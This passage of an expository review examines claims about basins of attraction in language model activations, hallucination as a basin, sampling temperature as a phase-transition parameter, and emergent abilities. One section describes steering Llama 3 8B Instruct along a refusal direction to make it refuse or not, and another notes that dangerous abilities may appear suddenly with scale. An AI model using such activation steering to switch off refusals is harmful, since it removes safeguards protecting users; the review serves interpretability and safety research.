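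Finlayson and colleagues measure norm growth and speed along this curve. Norm growth is the length of f(γ(θ)) divided by |x|. Speed is how fast f(γ(θ)) moves as θ changes, so neighbouring points come out close together where speed is low. Before the layers act, the speed is |x| everywhere, so a speed below |x| afterwards would be contraction in the ordinary sense. They instead compare one part of the circle with the rest, so their "compression" is also relative.

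In some experiments they removed the prompt, leaving only a start marker and the token under study, because earlier work, including Shinkle and Heimersheim's, had traced the effect to the feedforward blocks.

### Natural and synthetic activations

For comparison, they made three kinds of synthetic activation. The first pointed in random directions but had realistic lengths. For the second, they shuffled each coordinate's values among real activations. They drew the third and most realistic kind from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and correlations as real activations.

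Norm growth is modest near a natural activation and rises steeply farther along the circle, forming a valley. The natural activation often sits on a small bump at the bottom of this valley. Gaussian and shuffled activations also fall in the valley but mostly lack the bump, and at many layers their norms shrink while those of natural activations grow.

A single threshold on norm growth can therefore tell natural activations from synthetic ones. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random natural example above a random synthetic one, so guessing scores 0.5. At the best layer, the AUROC for natural against Gaussian activations was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. The score depends heavily on the layer. For Qwen, it was 0.69 at layer 16 and 0.48 at the last layer.

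These figures show that the layers respond differently to real activations than to very good imitations, but they aren't evidence of contraction or return. The length of an output doesn't measure whether neighbouring points have moved closer together.

Speed is more relevant. Over a single layer, it doesn't separate natural activations from synthetic ones, because synthetic activations also lie in slow stretches of the circle. The difference appears when the circle passes through two activations and the block has several layers. Speed then peaks between two natural activations, while two synthetic activations generally share one slow stretch. Finlayson and colleagues call the peak a barrier. Its height separated natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation.

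This is good evidence of relative contraction with a boundary. It agrees with the older *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), which reports that activations assembled from a model's learned features lack the plateaus that surround real activations.

These basins also differ from those of a Hopfield network, which sends a huge number of starting states to a few stored patterns. Pairs of natural activations drawn at random typically have a barrier between them, so there must be a great many basins, perhaps one for every clearly distinct input. The behavior Finlayson and colleagues describe is closer to that of a telephone line that removes small errors from whatever message it carries. They expect the structure to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, which may lie together on a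 continuous surface.

### Do disturbed activations return?

The closest Finlayson and colleagues came to a return test was inserting synthetic activations into Llama and letting the forward pass continue. The norm growth of these activations gradually approached natural values. Vectors pointing in random directions first grew far more than natural activations, then less, and then about as much. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model routing synthetic activations towards natural regions.

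There may be a more mundane explanation. Every layer adds something to the residual stream, and if it adds much the same thing whatever the input, the additions will eventually outweigh the synthetic vector. Suppose two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, and we add to each the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to both. The angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 8, but the distance between them doesn't change. The added vector has diluted the disturbance without correcting it.

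Pushing a natural activation and measuring its angle and distance from an unpushed copy at every later layer would distinguish dilution from correction. If both shrink, the layers are removing the disturbance. The synthetic activations can't be used for this comparison because they have no undisturbed path to return to.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) compared displaced activations with the path they would have taken if undisturbed. They summarised the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B by its two main directions of variation, chose a grid of points in that plane, and "teleported" the activation to each point at various layers. Activations teleported at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the undisturbed path, while those teleported at layer 0 or layer 31 often ended far from it.

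The failure at layer 31 means little, because there are no later layers in which the run could recover. The failure at layer 0 is harder to reconcile with Fernando and Guitchounts's summary, which places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. The test used only one prompt, a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also measured recovery only in the two-dimensional plane of the push, so a run could return in that plane while remaining displaced in the other 4,094 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts's description of the result as "akin to a pseudo-attractor" is about right.

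### Steering between basins

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One direction researchers steer along is the Assistant Axis, mentioned earlier in connection with chatbots drifting out of character. Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin into another, and that weak steering fails because the layers pull the activation back.

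Their first example is refusal. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests and mapped speed along that direction. Many tokens had two slow regions. The model's activations lay in one region when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the other when it refused to explain how to poison someone. Moving only the activation for the first token of the answer about the sky into the refusal region made the model refuse, and the activations for later tokens then fell in that region too.

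The push clearly caused the refusal, but it may not be what kept the refusal going, because the first words of the apology become part of the model's input once it has written them. One could test this by starting the response in an unsteered run with the same words and checking whether the later activations reach the same region. If they do, the refusal persists because of the text.

In the second example, which concerns language, activations were studied along the directions that separate English, Chinese and Greek. Each language's activations fell in their own slow region, and the English region was the largest. This led to a method for making the model continue an English text in Chinese. The experimenters first found the steering strength that worked best on average. They then tried choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point of lowest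 speed in the neighbouring region.

They tested both on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia, the source they had used to tune the fixed strength, and 10,000 from other web text. For the last row, they tried every strength on each token and used the one that best avoided non-Chinese output.

| How the strength is chosen | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other web text: non-Chinese | Other web text: Chinese |
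|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Lowest speed, per token | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best possible, per token | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

Finlayson and colleagues' headline figures, 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese ones, are relative changes for the web text. The absolute differences are 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. The method covers about 40 per cent of the distance between the tuned strength and the best possible one on the web text, and about 9 per cent on Wikipedia.

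This is the strongest causal result in the paper, because the experimenters used a map of the activations to choose where to steer, and steering there helped. But some of the gain may come from adjusting the strength for each token, whether or not the adjustment uses speed. The result would be more convincing if the method were compared with a per-token rule that ignores speed, such as moving every activation until it matches the average Chinese activation along the steering direction.

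The method also does not test attraction, because it puts the activation at the bottom of the supposed basin. If the basin attracts activations, one that starts somewhat off the bottom should work nearly as well, and later layers should bring it closer to the one that started at the bottom.

### Other ways to be robust

A model can withstand disturbances without having basins. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which studies the effects of interfering with whole layers, suggests that redundancy partly explains this robustness. It points to the residual connections, which carry each vector past a block as well as through it. This creates many parallel paths, so if one is damaged, others still deliver the information. On this account, the disturbance may persist to the last layer without mattering much, whereas in a basin the disturbance itself should shrink.

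Layers can also correct each other without any basin. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between the two additions was about −0.2, so if both have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and then grew.

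When Patrawala and colleagues altered the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the correction is a response to that addition. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. These corrections occur in ordinary, undisturbed passes and are relative to whatever the previous layer wrote, whereas in a basin they would have to move the activations toward a particular state.

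Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether plateaus are shaped in a way that would help correct errors. A model seems to store more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap and interfere. A good error-correction mechanism would respond to a push along one genuine feature but suppress a push spread over several. They built candidate feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For pairs of these directions, they pushed activations along each direction alone and along mixtures of the two.

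Let a and b be the amounts of push along the two directions at the edge of the plateau, and let a₁ and b₁ be the amounts needed when pushing along each alone. They fitted

(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, a mixture has to go as far as a pure push. For feature directions in six models, p was typically about 2.3, while random directions gave about 2. When p is 2.3, the formula implies that an even mixture has to go about 5 per cent farther. The effect is therefore consistent but small, though it would be larger if the candidate directions only approximate the models' real features.

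Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that maps activations back onto a surface where natural activations lie. This mechanism would resemble the rodent compass and its ring. A plateau's shape isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it comes from comparing activations only at the start and end of a stretch of layers.

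### Concept attractors

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) claims more broadly that each concept has its own attractor. Prompts about *The Lord of the Rings* produce similar activations at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B even when they share almost no words. The same is true of prompts about Harry Potter and of prompts about Star Wars. Chytas and Singh average the activations for each concept and call the average its attractor. When they converted the *Lord of the Rings* average into words, they got "Auckland", although the prompts had not mentioned New Zealand, where the films were shot.

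To connect this with dynamics, the paper replaces the model's layers with repeated application of one map, V → MV + t, where V is an activation, M is a matrix and t is a vector. For each concept, it fits M and t to carry the starting activations as closely as possible to those at layer 24, with M constrained to shrink every vector.

Requiring the fitted map to shrink the distances between vectors guarantees an attractor whatever the data, because any such map has exactly one resting point and every starting vector converges to it. The fit can show that a shrinking map imitates the layers fairly well for one concept, but not that the layers shrink distances. It also doesn't show separate basins, since the map fitted to Tolkien prompts would send a Star Wars prompt to the Tolkien point too.

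The clusters also appear at different depths, around layer 19 for programming languages and layer 27 for natural languages. If the layers were holding activations in place, we would expect a cluster to persist once it had formed. Searching for the layer with the clearest cluster doesn't test whether it persists.

The averages are still useful. Chytas and Singh blocked answers about certain fictional authors whenever the activations came too close to an author's stored average. With the smallest set of authors, this almost eliminated the unwanted answers without reducing the model's general usefulness. The method only requires that activations about the same author resemble each other, so "cluster" would be as accurate as "attractor" here.

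### Hallucination as a basin

Two papers from April 2026 apply the idea to hallucination, in which a model fluently states something false. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) defines the centre of the basin as the average activation over uninformative prompts, such as single words. It proposes that a model hallucinates when its activations fall back to this default and no longer reflect the question.

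Their central theorem assumes that an activation starts within distance r of the centre, and that each layer in a stretch multiplies its distance from the centre by at most α, with α below 1. After k layers, the distance is then at most αᵏr. With α = 0.9 and 20 layers, that is about an eighth of r. The theorem is correct, but it assumes the contraction that makes the region a basin, so it leaves open whether real layers contract in this way.

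Cherukuri and Varshney's main evidence is instead how well activations for true and false answers separate. In Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and a small Qwen model, separation was nearly perfect on two sets of factual questions (AUROC 0.98 to 1.00). It was weaker (about 0.74 to 0.77) on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They explain that questions with one right answer produce a single clear basin, while misconceptions produce several that overlap with the truth.

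The pattern reverses in the two larger models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.57 on factual questions and 0.94 on misconceptions, and Mistral 7B scored 0.70 and 0.94. In the smallest Llama, separation on one of the factual sets was already perfect at layer 1. A trajectory has hardly begun at that layer, so the true and false answers in that set probably differ in some superficial way.

They also moved activations for true answers towards the average for false ones, and found that this raised the probability of hallucination more than moving them in control directions did. They describe this probability as the output of a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of activation apart. Moving an activation towards the average for a class will raise a classifier's score for that class whether or not the model has a basin there.

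### Corrupting and correcting an answer

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, reports a more direct intervention on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. For instance, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon", the former capital.

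Akarlar then used activation patching between runs of the same prompt. At one layer, the program replaced the newest token's activation in one run with the activation from another, then continued generating. Each condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

Putting an activation from a hallucinated run into a correct one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, with the highest rate at layer 20. The reverse swap made a hallucinated answer correct in at most 33.3 per cent, with the highest rate at layer 24. Without any swap, 10.4 per cent of fresh samples were correct. Swapping at four successive tokens instead of one raised the correction rate at layer 20 from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

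Each of the two peak rates is the highest among 28 layers, and both are unstable. The same swap, at layer 20 and the first token after the fork, corrupted 87.5 per cent of answers in one part of the study and 58.3 per cent in another. The averages over all layers are more reliable and still differ greatly, at 68.5 per cent for corruption and 16.0 per cent for correction.

But the study gives no baseline for corruption to match the 10.4 per cent for correction. In Akarlar's samples from the 27 prompts, the model hallucinated 55 per cent of the time and was correct 32 per cent of the time, with the rest unclear. The eight prompts used for patching must produce errors more often, since only 10.4 per cent of their unpatched samples were correct. If a patch only erased the run's earlier choice, so that the model in effect answered afresh, we would expect about 10 per cent correction and probably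 at least 55 per cent corruption, which is not far from the averages.

Spoiling an answer is also generally easier than repairing one. Almost half of the 27 prompts contain a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and the model has to contradict the premise to complete them correctly, whereas it can go wrong just by continuing from it. Akarlar tried activations from unrelated prompts as a control for correction but not for corruption, where they might have spoiled answers as often as the hallucinated ones did.

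Words already written can explain why an answer persists. Once "Yangon" is in the text, it stays in the model's input at every later step, and a patch at one layer doesn't remove it. Swapping activations at several successive tokens works better, as we would expect if each swap has to counteract a word that is still in the input. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input for everything that follows. The changed input accounts for persistence in both directions, and the model's tendency towards error can account for the asymmetry, so neither result requires a basin.

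In ordinary generation, the state is the text, and the activations carry no memory beyond it. If a hallucination has a basin, that basin must therefore be a set of texts, like the basins proposed for the text loops and conversations.

A simple control would edit the text instead of the activations. One would replace "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw" in a wrong run, do the reverse in a correct run, and sample the rest of each answer many times. If the answers follow the new word, conditioning on the text is enough to explain them. If the wrong answer often returns after the word has changed, a basin might explain why.

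## Sampling temperature as a control parameter

The analogy with physics is closest to literal for sampling temperature. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the program picks token i with probability

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …),

where sᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. This is the rule that governs the magnet in the first section, with the score in place of minus the energy. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top one gets 87 per cent of the probability at T = 0.5, 67 per cent at T = 1 and 51 per cent at T = 2.

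These percentages change smoothly with T, and so does any average over texts of a fixed length. A phase transition therefore requires the system size to grow, which here means the text length, N.

The formula holds for each token but not for whole texts. Suppose a model begins with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B. Each A text has a probability of 6 per cent, and the B text has 40 per cent. A physical system with these probabilities at T = 1 would settle into the B text as it cooled, because that text has the lowest energy. A language model at temperature zero writes an A text, because it selects the more likely first token before it generates the ending.

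If the energy of a text is defined as minus the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, lowering this model's temperature from 1 to 0 raises the average energy of its texts from 2.05 to 2.81. Cooling a physical system in equilibrium never raises its average energy. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in a real model at very low temperatures. Theorems about magnets therefore don't automatically apply to generated text, and researchers have to look for a phase transition in the text itself.

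### Correlations in generated text

Small models without chat training tend to repeat a phrase endlessly at low temperatures and write nonsense at high ones. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) asked whether a phase transition separates these two behaviors. They mainly used Pythia 160M, a small open model trained on English. For most measurements, they sampled 10,000 texts at each temperature and length, giving the model only a start marker and sampling without excluding unlikely tokens.

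Nakaishi and colleagues used a program to label each word with its part of speech, and measured how much more often two positions both held proper nouns than they would if the positions were independent. At a sampling temperature of T = 0.4, this correlation levelled off at a positive value as the distance Δ between the positions grew. At T = 1, it fell slowly, roughly as Δ^(−0.2). At T = 1.6, it fell clearly faster, though the data were not enough to tell whether the fall was exponential.

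Their size test uses the quantity

τ = N × (the variance, from text to text, of the share of proper nouns).

If words were independent, the variance in the proportion of proper nouns between texts would fall as 1/N, where N is the text length, and τ would stay constant. But if half the texts loop on a phrase with 10 per cent proper nouns and half on one with 30 per cent, the variance never falls below 0.01. The difference between the two groups alone adds 1 to τ at N = 100 and 10 at N = 1,000.

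Nakaishi and colleagues found that τ grows in proportion to N below about T = 1 and levels off above it, and concluded that there is a critical temperature near 1. The pattern also appeared in four larger Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, in models of five other languages, and when they recorded only whether each character was a space. It was absent at the start of training and appeared around step 128 of 143,000.

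This is stronger evidence than a steep curve at one size, because τ behaves differently on the two sides of the transition as the texts get longer. But the transition can't be exact for a model with a fixed context window. Above temperature zero, such a model has a single stationary distribution, so its correlations must eventually decay exponentially, though this might only show in astronomically long texts. An exact transition would require the window to grow with the text, but the change could still be sharp enough for practical purposes.

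The low-temperature texts also fall into many different loops. One text repeated "The number of schools in the United States", which with its line breaks makes a cycle of nine tags. Nakaishi and colleagues looked for such cycles as peaks in a frequency spectrum and found that the number of peaks grows with N, whereas a limit cycle has a single period. But they counted only peaks above a fixed height, and the peaks get taller as texts get longer, so part of the growth may come from rare loops becoming detectable. Each text seems to reach its own metastable loop, and the "phase" describes the whole collection of texts.

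It is unclear how much of this applies to current chatbots, which rarely loop even at low temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that chatbot text would also degenerate eventually, but only at lengths beyond practical use.

### Why power laws suggest criticality

In a magnet made up of small magnets that interact only with their neighbours, the correlation between two of them falls exponentially with distance above the critical temperature, for example by half every ten steps. Below the critical temperature, the correlation levels off, because most of the small magnets point the same way however far apart they are. At the critical temperature, it follows a power law, falling by a fixed factor every time the distance doubles.

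Nakaishi and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.2, so the correlation falls to 87 per cent of its value each time the distance between words doubles. Increasing the distance from 10 words to 1,000 leaves 40 per cent of the correlation, whereas a correlation that halved every ten words would practically vanish. Human writing also shows power laws, both in its correlations and in its word frequencies. Nakaishi and colleagues therefore propose that natural language itself is at a critical point between repetition and nonsense.

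They add that the model fits real text best at T = 1, close to the critical temperature. But training minimises the prediction error at T = 1, so we would expect the best fit there whether or not the model had a transition. The change in correlations near T = 1 is more informative.

Power laws can also arise without a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, studied an artificial language in which a single starting symbol produces two symbols, and each new symbol does the same, giving 1,024 tokens after ten levels. They computed exact next-token probabilities and sampled texts at different temperatures, as if from a model that had learned the language perfectly.

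At every temperature tested, the information that one token carried about another followed a power law in the distance between them. The exponent rose smoothly with temperature. No plateau or exponential decay appeared, although at high temperatures as few as three levels of the tree could be distinguished from noise.

The tree explains why. Two tokens are related through their nearest common ancestor, and doubling the distance between them typically adds one link on each side. If each link preserves 90 per cent of the correlation, every doubling leaves 81 per cent, which is a power law. Temperature changes how much each link preserves, and so changes only the exponent. (Kühn and Rosenow offer this as an approximate interpretation, since it comes from a simpler model with a different kind of temperature.)

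This makes the power law at T = 1 much weaker evidence of criticality, because sentences and documents also have a nested structure. It also complicates the size test. If correlations fall as Δ^(−η), τ grows without limit when η is below 1 and levels off when η is above 1. A smooth rise in η past 1 could therefore change τ from growing without limit to levelling off, even though the correlations followed a power law on both sides of η = 1.

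But a tree like this does not produce a plateau, or a τ that grows in proportion to N. Nakaishi and colleagues found both at low temperatures, so their case rests more on the repetitive texts than on the power law. Kühn and Rosenow say their result doesn't rule out a transition in trained models. Their sampler uses the exact probabilities, whereas a trained model only approximates them, and its approximation may be poor for text unlike its training data, such as a phrase it has already repeated five times.

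### The random language model

A longer-running dispute concerns random grammars. In *Random Language Model*, DeGiuli (2018) studied grammars that repeatedly replace a category with two other categories or with a word, much as a sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The rules have random weights, and a "temperature" ε sets how unequal the weights are. At high ε, all rules are about equally likely and the sentences are noise. In simulations, the entropy (unpredictability) of the sentences began to drop steeply as ε fell past a certain value. DeGiuli called this a phase transition.

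Lowering ε gives a different set of grammars, while lowering the sampling temperature changes only how the program picks tokens, not the model itself. A transition in ε is therefore not evidence of a transition in sampling temperature.

*Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model* (Nakaishi and Hukushima, 2021) argues that even the transition in ε does not exist. The proposed order parameter depends on how often each category appears, which depends on the probabilities of passing from a category to those below it. With finitely many categories, these frequencies vary smoothly with ε even in an infinitely large tree. The paper shows this for trees whose branches never end and supports it with simulations for other trees. The argument has the same form as the one about fixed context windows, since both concern systems with finitely many states.

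In simulations with up to ten categories, the apparent critical value of ε fell towards zero as the number of categories grew, so Nakaishi and Hukushima also saw no sign of a transition in the limit of infinitely many categories. Lalegani and De Giuli (2023), in *Robustness of the Random Language Model*, replied that this fall is expected, because the right control parameter is ε multiplied by a power of log n, where n is the number of categories. They also argued that ten categories are too few to establish how fast the critical value falls.

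*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) works out the limit in which n goes to infinity while x = ε log n stays fixed, and finds three transitions. Below x = 1, the two categories that a rule produces become correlated. Below x = 1/2, some categories become more common than others. At x = 1/8, the grammar freezes onto a few preferred rules, and the entropy per symbol stops growing with n. The last result relies on an approximation, which the paper checks against simulations.

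Finite grammars show only crossovers. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, explains that these sharpen so slowly because the behaviour depends mainly on log n, where n is the number of categories. Doubling log n requires squaring n, for example from 40 categories to 1,600.

Giorlandino and colleagues say that this settles the debate, and it does reconcile most of the results, since the rescaled limit has a transition even though no finite grammar does. It is still unclear whether that limit is relevant to language. Nakaishi and Hukushima doubted that it is, because a language expresses unlimited meanings with finitely many symbols. Giorlandino and colleagues answer that the number of categories becomes very large when they are marked for case, tense, gender and so on.

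The paper also compares its theory with a trained model, OLMo 2. With two fitted constants, the theory closely matches how the model's predictions improve as it sees more context. This match may be evidence about the structure of the text the model predicts, but it doesn't test what happens when the sampling temperature changes.

### Grammars in which neighbours matter

Nakaishi and Hukushima suggested that a transition might need a grammar whose rules depend on context. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues built such a grammar in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026). A symbol occasionally splits into two copies of itself. Attempts to change a symbol into a different one are much more frequent, and a temperature controls how strongly these changes favour matching the immediate neighbours.

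With 20 symbols and texts of up to 4,096 symbols, a transition appeared at a temperature of about 0.24, and the signs of it were stronger in longer texts. Correlations followed a power law throughout the low-temperature phase, not just at the critical point. Physicists call this kind of transition a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition.

The result is surprising because a line of magnets in equilibrium has no transition above temperature zero if only neighbours interact. Toji and colleagues suggest that the transition is possible here because the text grows. Two symbols that are now far apart may have been neighbours when the text was short, and they may still be correlated as a result. This resembles the way common ancestors link symbols in Kühn and Rosenow's tree.

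They conclude that such transitions come from the intrinsic nature of language. That seems too strong, because their text grows by splitting symbols in the middle and revising them, whereas a language model adds tokens at the end and doesn't change the earlier ones. A trained model may not need this mechanism to have a transition. Attention lets a token depend directly on distant ones, and as Arnold and colleagues note, even a line of magnets can have a transition if its interactions reach far enough.

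### Detecting transitions from the output alone

Arnold and colleagues compare entire output distributions, so they don't have to choose a particular quantity to measure, as all these studies did. For each temperature, they ask how well an ideal observer could tell whether a text was generated slightly below or slightly above it. The score is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if the observer is always right. A peak in the score marks a possible transition.

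The method finds rapid changes of any kind. One test asked an instruction-tuned Mistral model whether different numbers were larger than 42, and the method's score peaked around 42. The model's behaviour does change there, but the test involves no system size that could go to infinity.

For one prompt, Pythia 70M had peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues describe the output as frozen below the lower peak, sensible between the two and random above the upper one. The lower peak need not involve any interaction between tokens. If the two best candidates for one token differ in score by 0.05, the better one gets 52 per cent of their combined probability at T = 0.5, 92 per cent at 0.02 and over 99 per cent at 0.01. One near-tie could produce the lower peak, which would fit their finding that the peaks depend strongly on the prompt.

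They say the upper peak may be better described as a crossover. A similar peak appeared in a simple model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of the other words.

We don't know whether either peak gets sharper as texts get longer, because every text had ten tokens and Arnold and colleagues left the effect of length to future work. Repeating the measurement on longer texts would not be enough to find out, because an observer with enough text can tell even close temperatures apart. The score then approaches 1 over a wide range of temperatures, and the peaks may flatten.

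A better measure is the Fisher information, which their score approximates when the temperature steps are very small. Fisher information adds across independent tokens, so a text ten times as long gives a peak ten times as high with the same shape. If there is a phase transition, we would usually expect the peak to narrow and the information per token at its top to keep growing as the text gets longer. Measuring the peak for texts of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would directly test for a transition.

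*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes go from meaningful text to nonsense at the same temperature, and describes the change as second-order. The agreement suggests that the change isn't peculiar to one model, but comparing model sizes doesn't show whether the change sharpens as the texts get longer.

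## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Training loss usually falls smoothly and predictably as developers build larger models and train them on more text, but scores on particular tests sometimes don't improve in the same way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases where small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and likened such a change to a phase transition.

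Wei and colleagues used "phase transition" to mean a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. This is much weaker than the definition in the first section, because it doesn't require the change to sharpen as a system grows, and whether a change qualifies depends on how well people can forecast. *Emergence* (2025), a review across several sciences, nevertheless credits them with making the idea rigorous and calls it "more than just a physics metaphor". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is more careful and uses the term for any qualitative shift, without assuming a discontinuity. It also explains why safety researchers care. If a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, tests on a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model.

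### What the plots show

Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against the computation used to train each model, on a logarithmic scale. Each point is a separate model, so the curve is not a trajectory.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning even at its full 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion weights and without the changes they had suggested.

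The models in these plots are few and differ widely in size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. Without scores for models between 13 and 175 billion weights, we can't tell whether the score jumps at some size or climbs steadily between them.

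The number of weights is also the only quantity Wei and colleagues name that could serve as the system size. They add that the number of weights at which a given ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

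| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model eliminates four of its five errors per answer between the first row and the second, but it still fails most questions. Its score then rises from 35 to 90 per cent by the last row, although it eliminates less than one more error per answer.

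Treating errors as independent is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but it fits the addition scores above quite well. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right. Accuracy per digit therefore rises by about 19 points per doubling of size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so it does not accelerate as the models grow.

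To connect scores with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights, N. The exact-match score is then

score = e^(−L(c/N)^a),

where c and a are positive constants. In this formula, lengthening the answer has the same effect as shrinking the model by some factor. On a logarithmic size axis, longer answers therefore move the curve to the right without changing its shape. If a = 1, for example, the model has to grow 22-fold for its score to go from 10 to 90 per cent, however long the answer is. So on this account the rise is not a phase transition with answer length as the system size.

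Short tests make small models look worse than they are. A model with a true score of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, which would make it seem wholly incapable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of token changes needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

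"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The latter gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used these two scores. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

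Some jumps may be luck, because BIG-Bench allows so many combinations of test, score and model family. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million, though the figures they give multiply to about 88,000.)

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved steadily with size when measured by average error. When measured by the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the measure counted only whole sequences classified correctly. These experiments show that the choice of measure can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are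 not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general mechanism for sudden jumps, in which a test converts a continuous hidden score into pass or fail. On a single multiple-choice question, the result flips abruptly. But a multiple-choice benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size.

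### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in 2022, when they warned that exact match can hide gradual improvement. They showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved with model size even while the scores stayed near chance. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei replied that exact match is often what we care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it is unclear how much credit 37 deserves. Wei also pointed to a task, transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the continuous loss has a large kink. Smooth scores would matter more if researchers could use them to forecast exact-match scores, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

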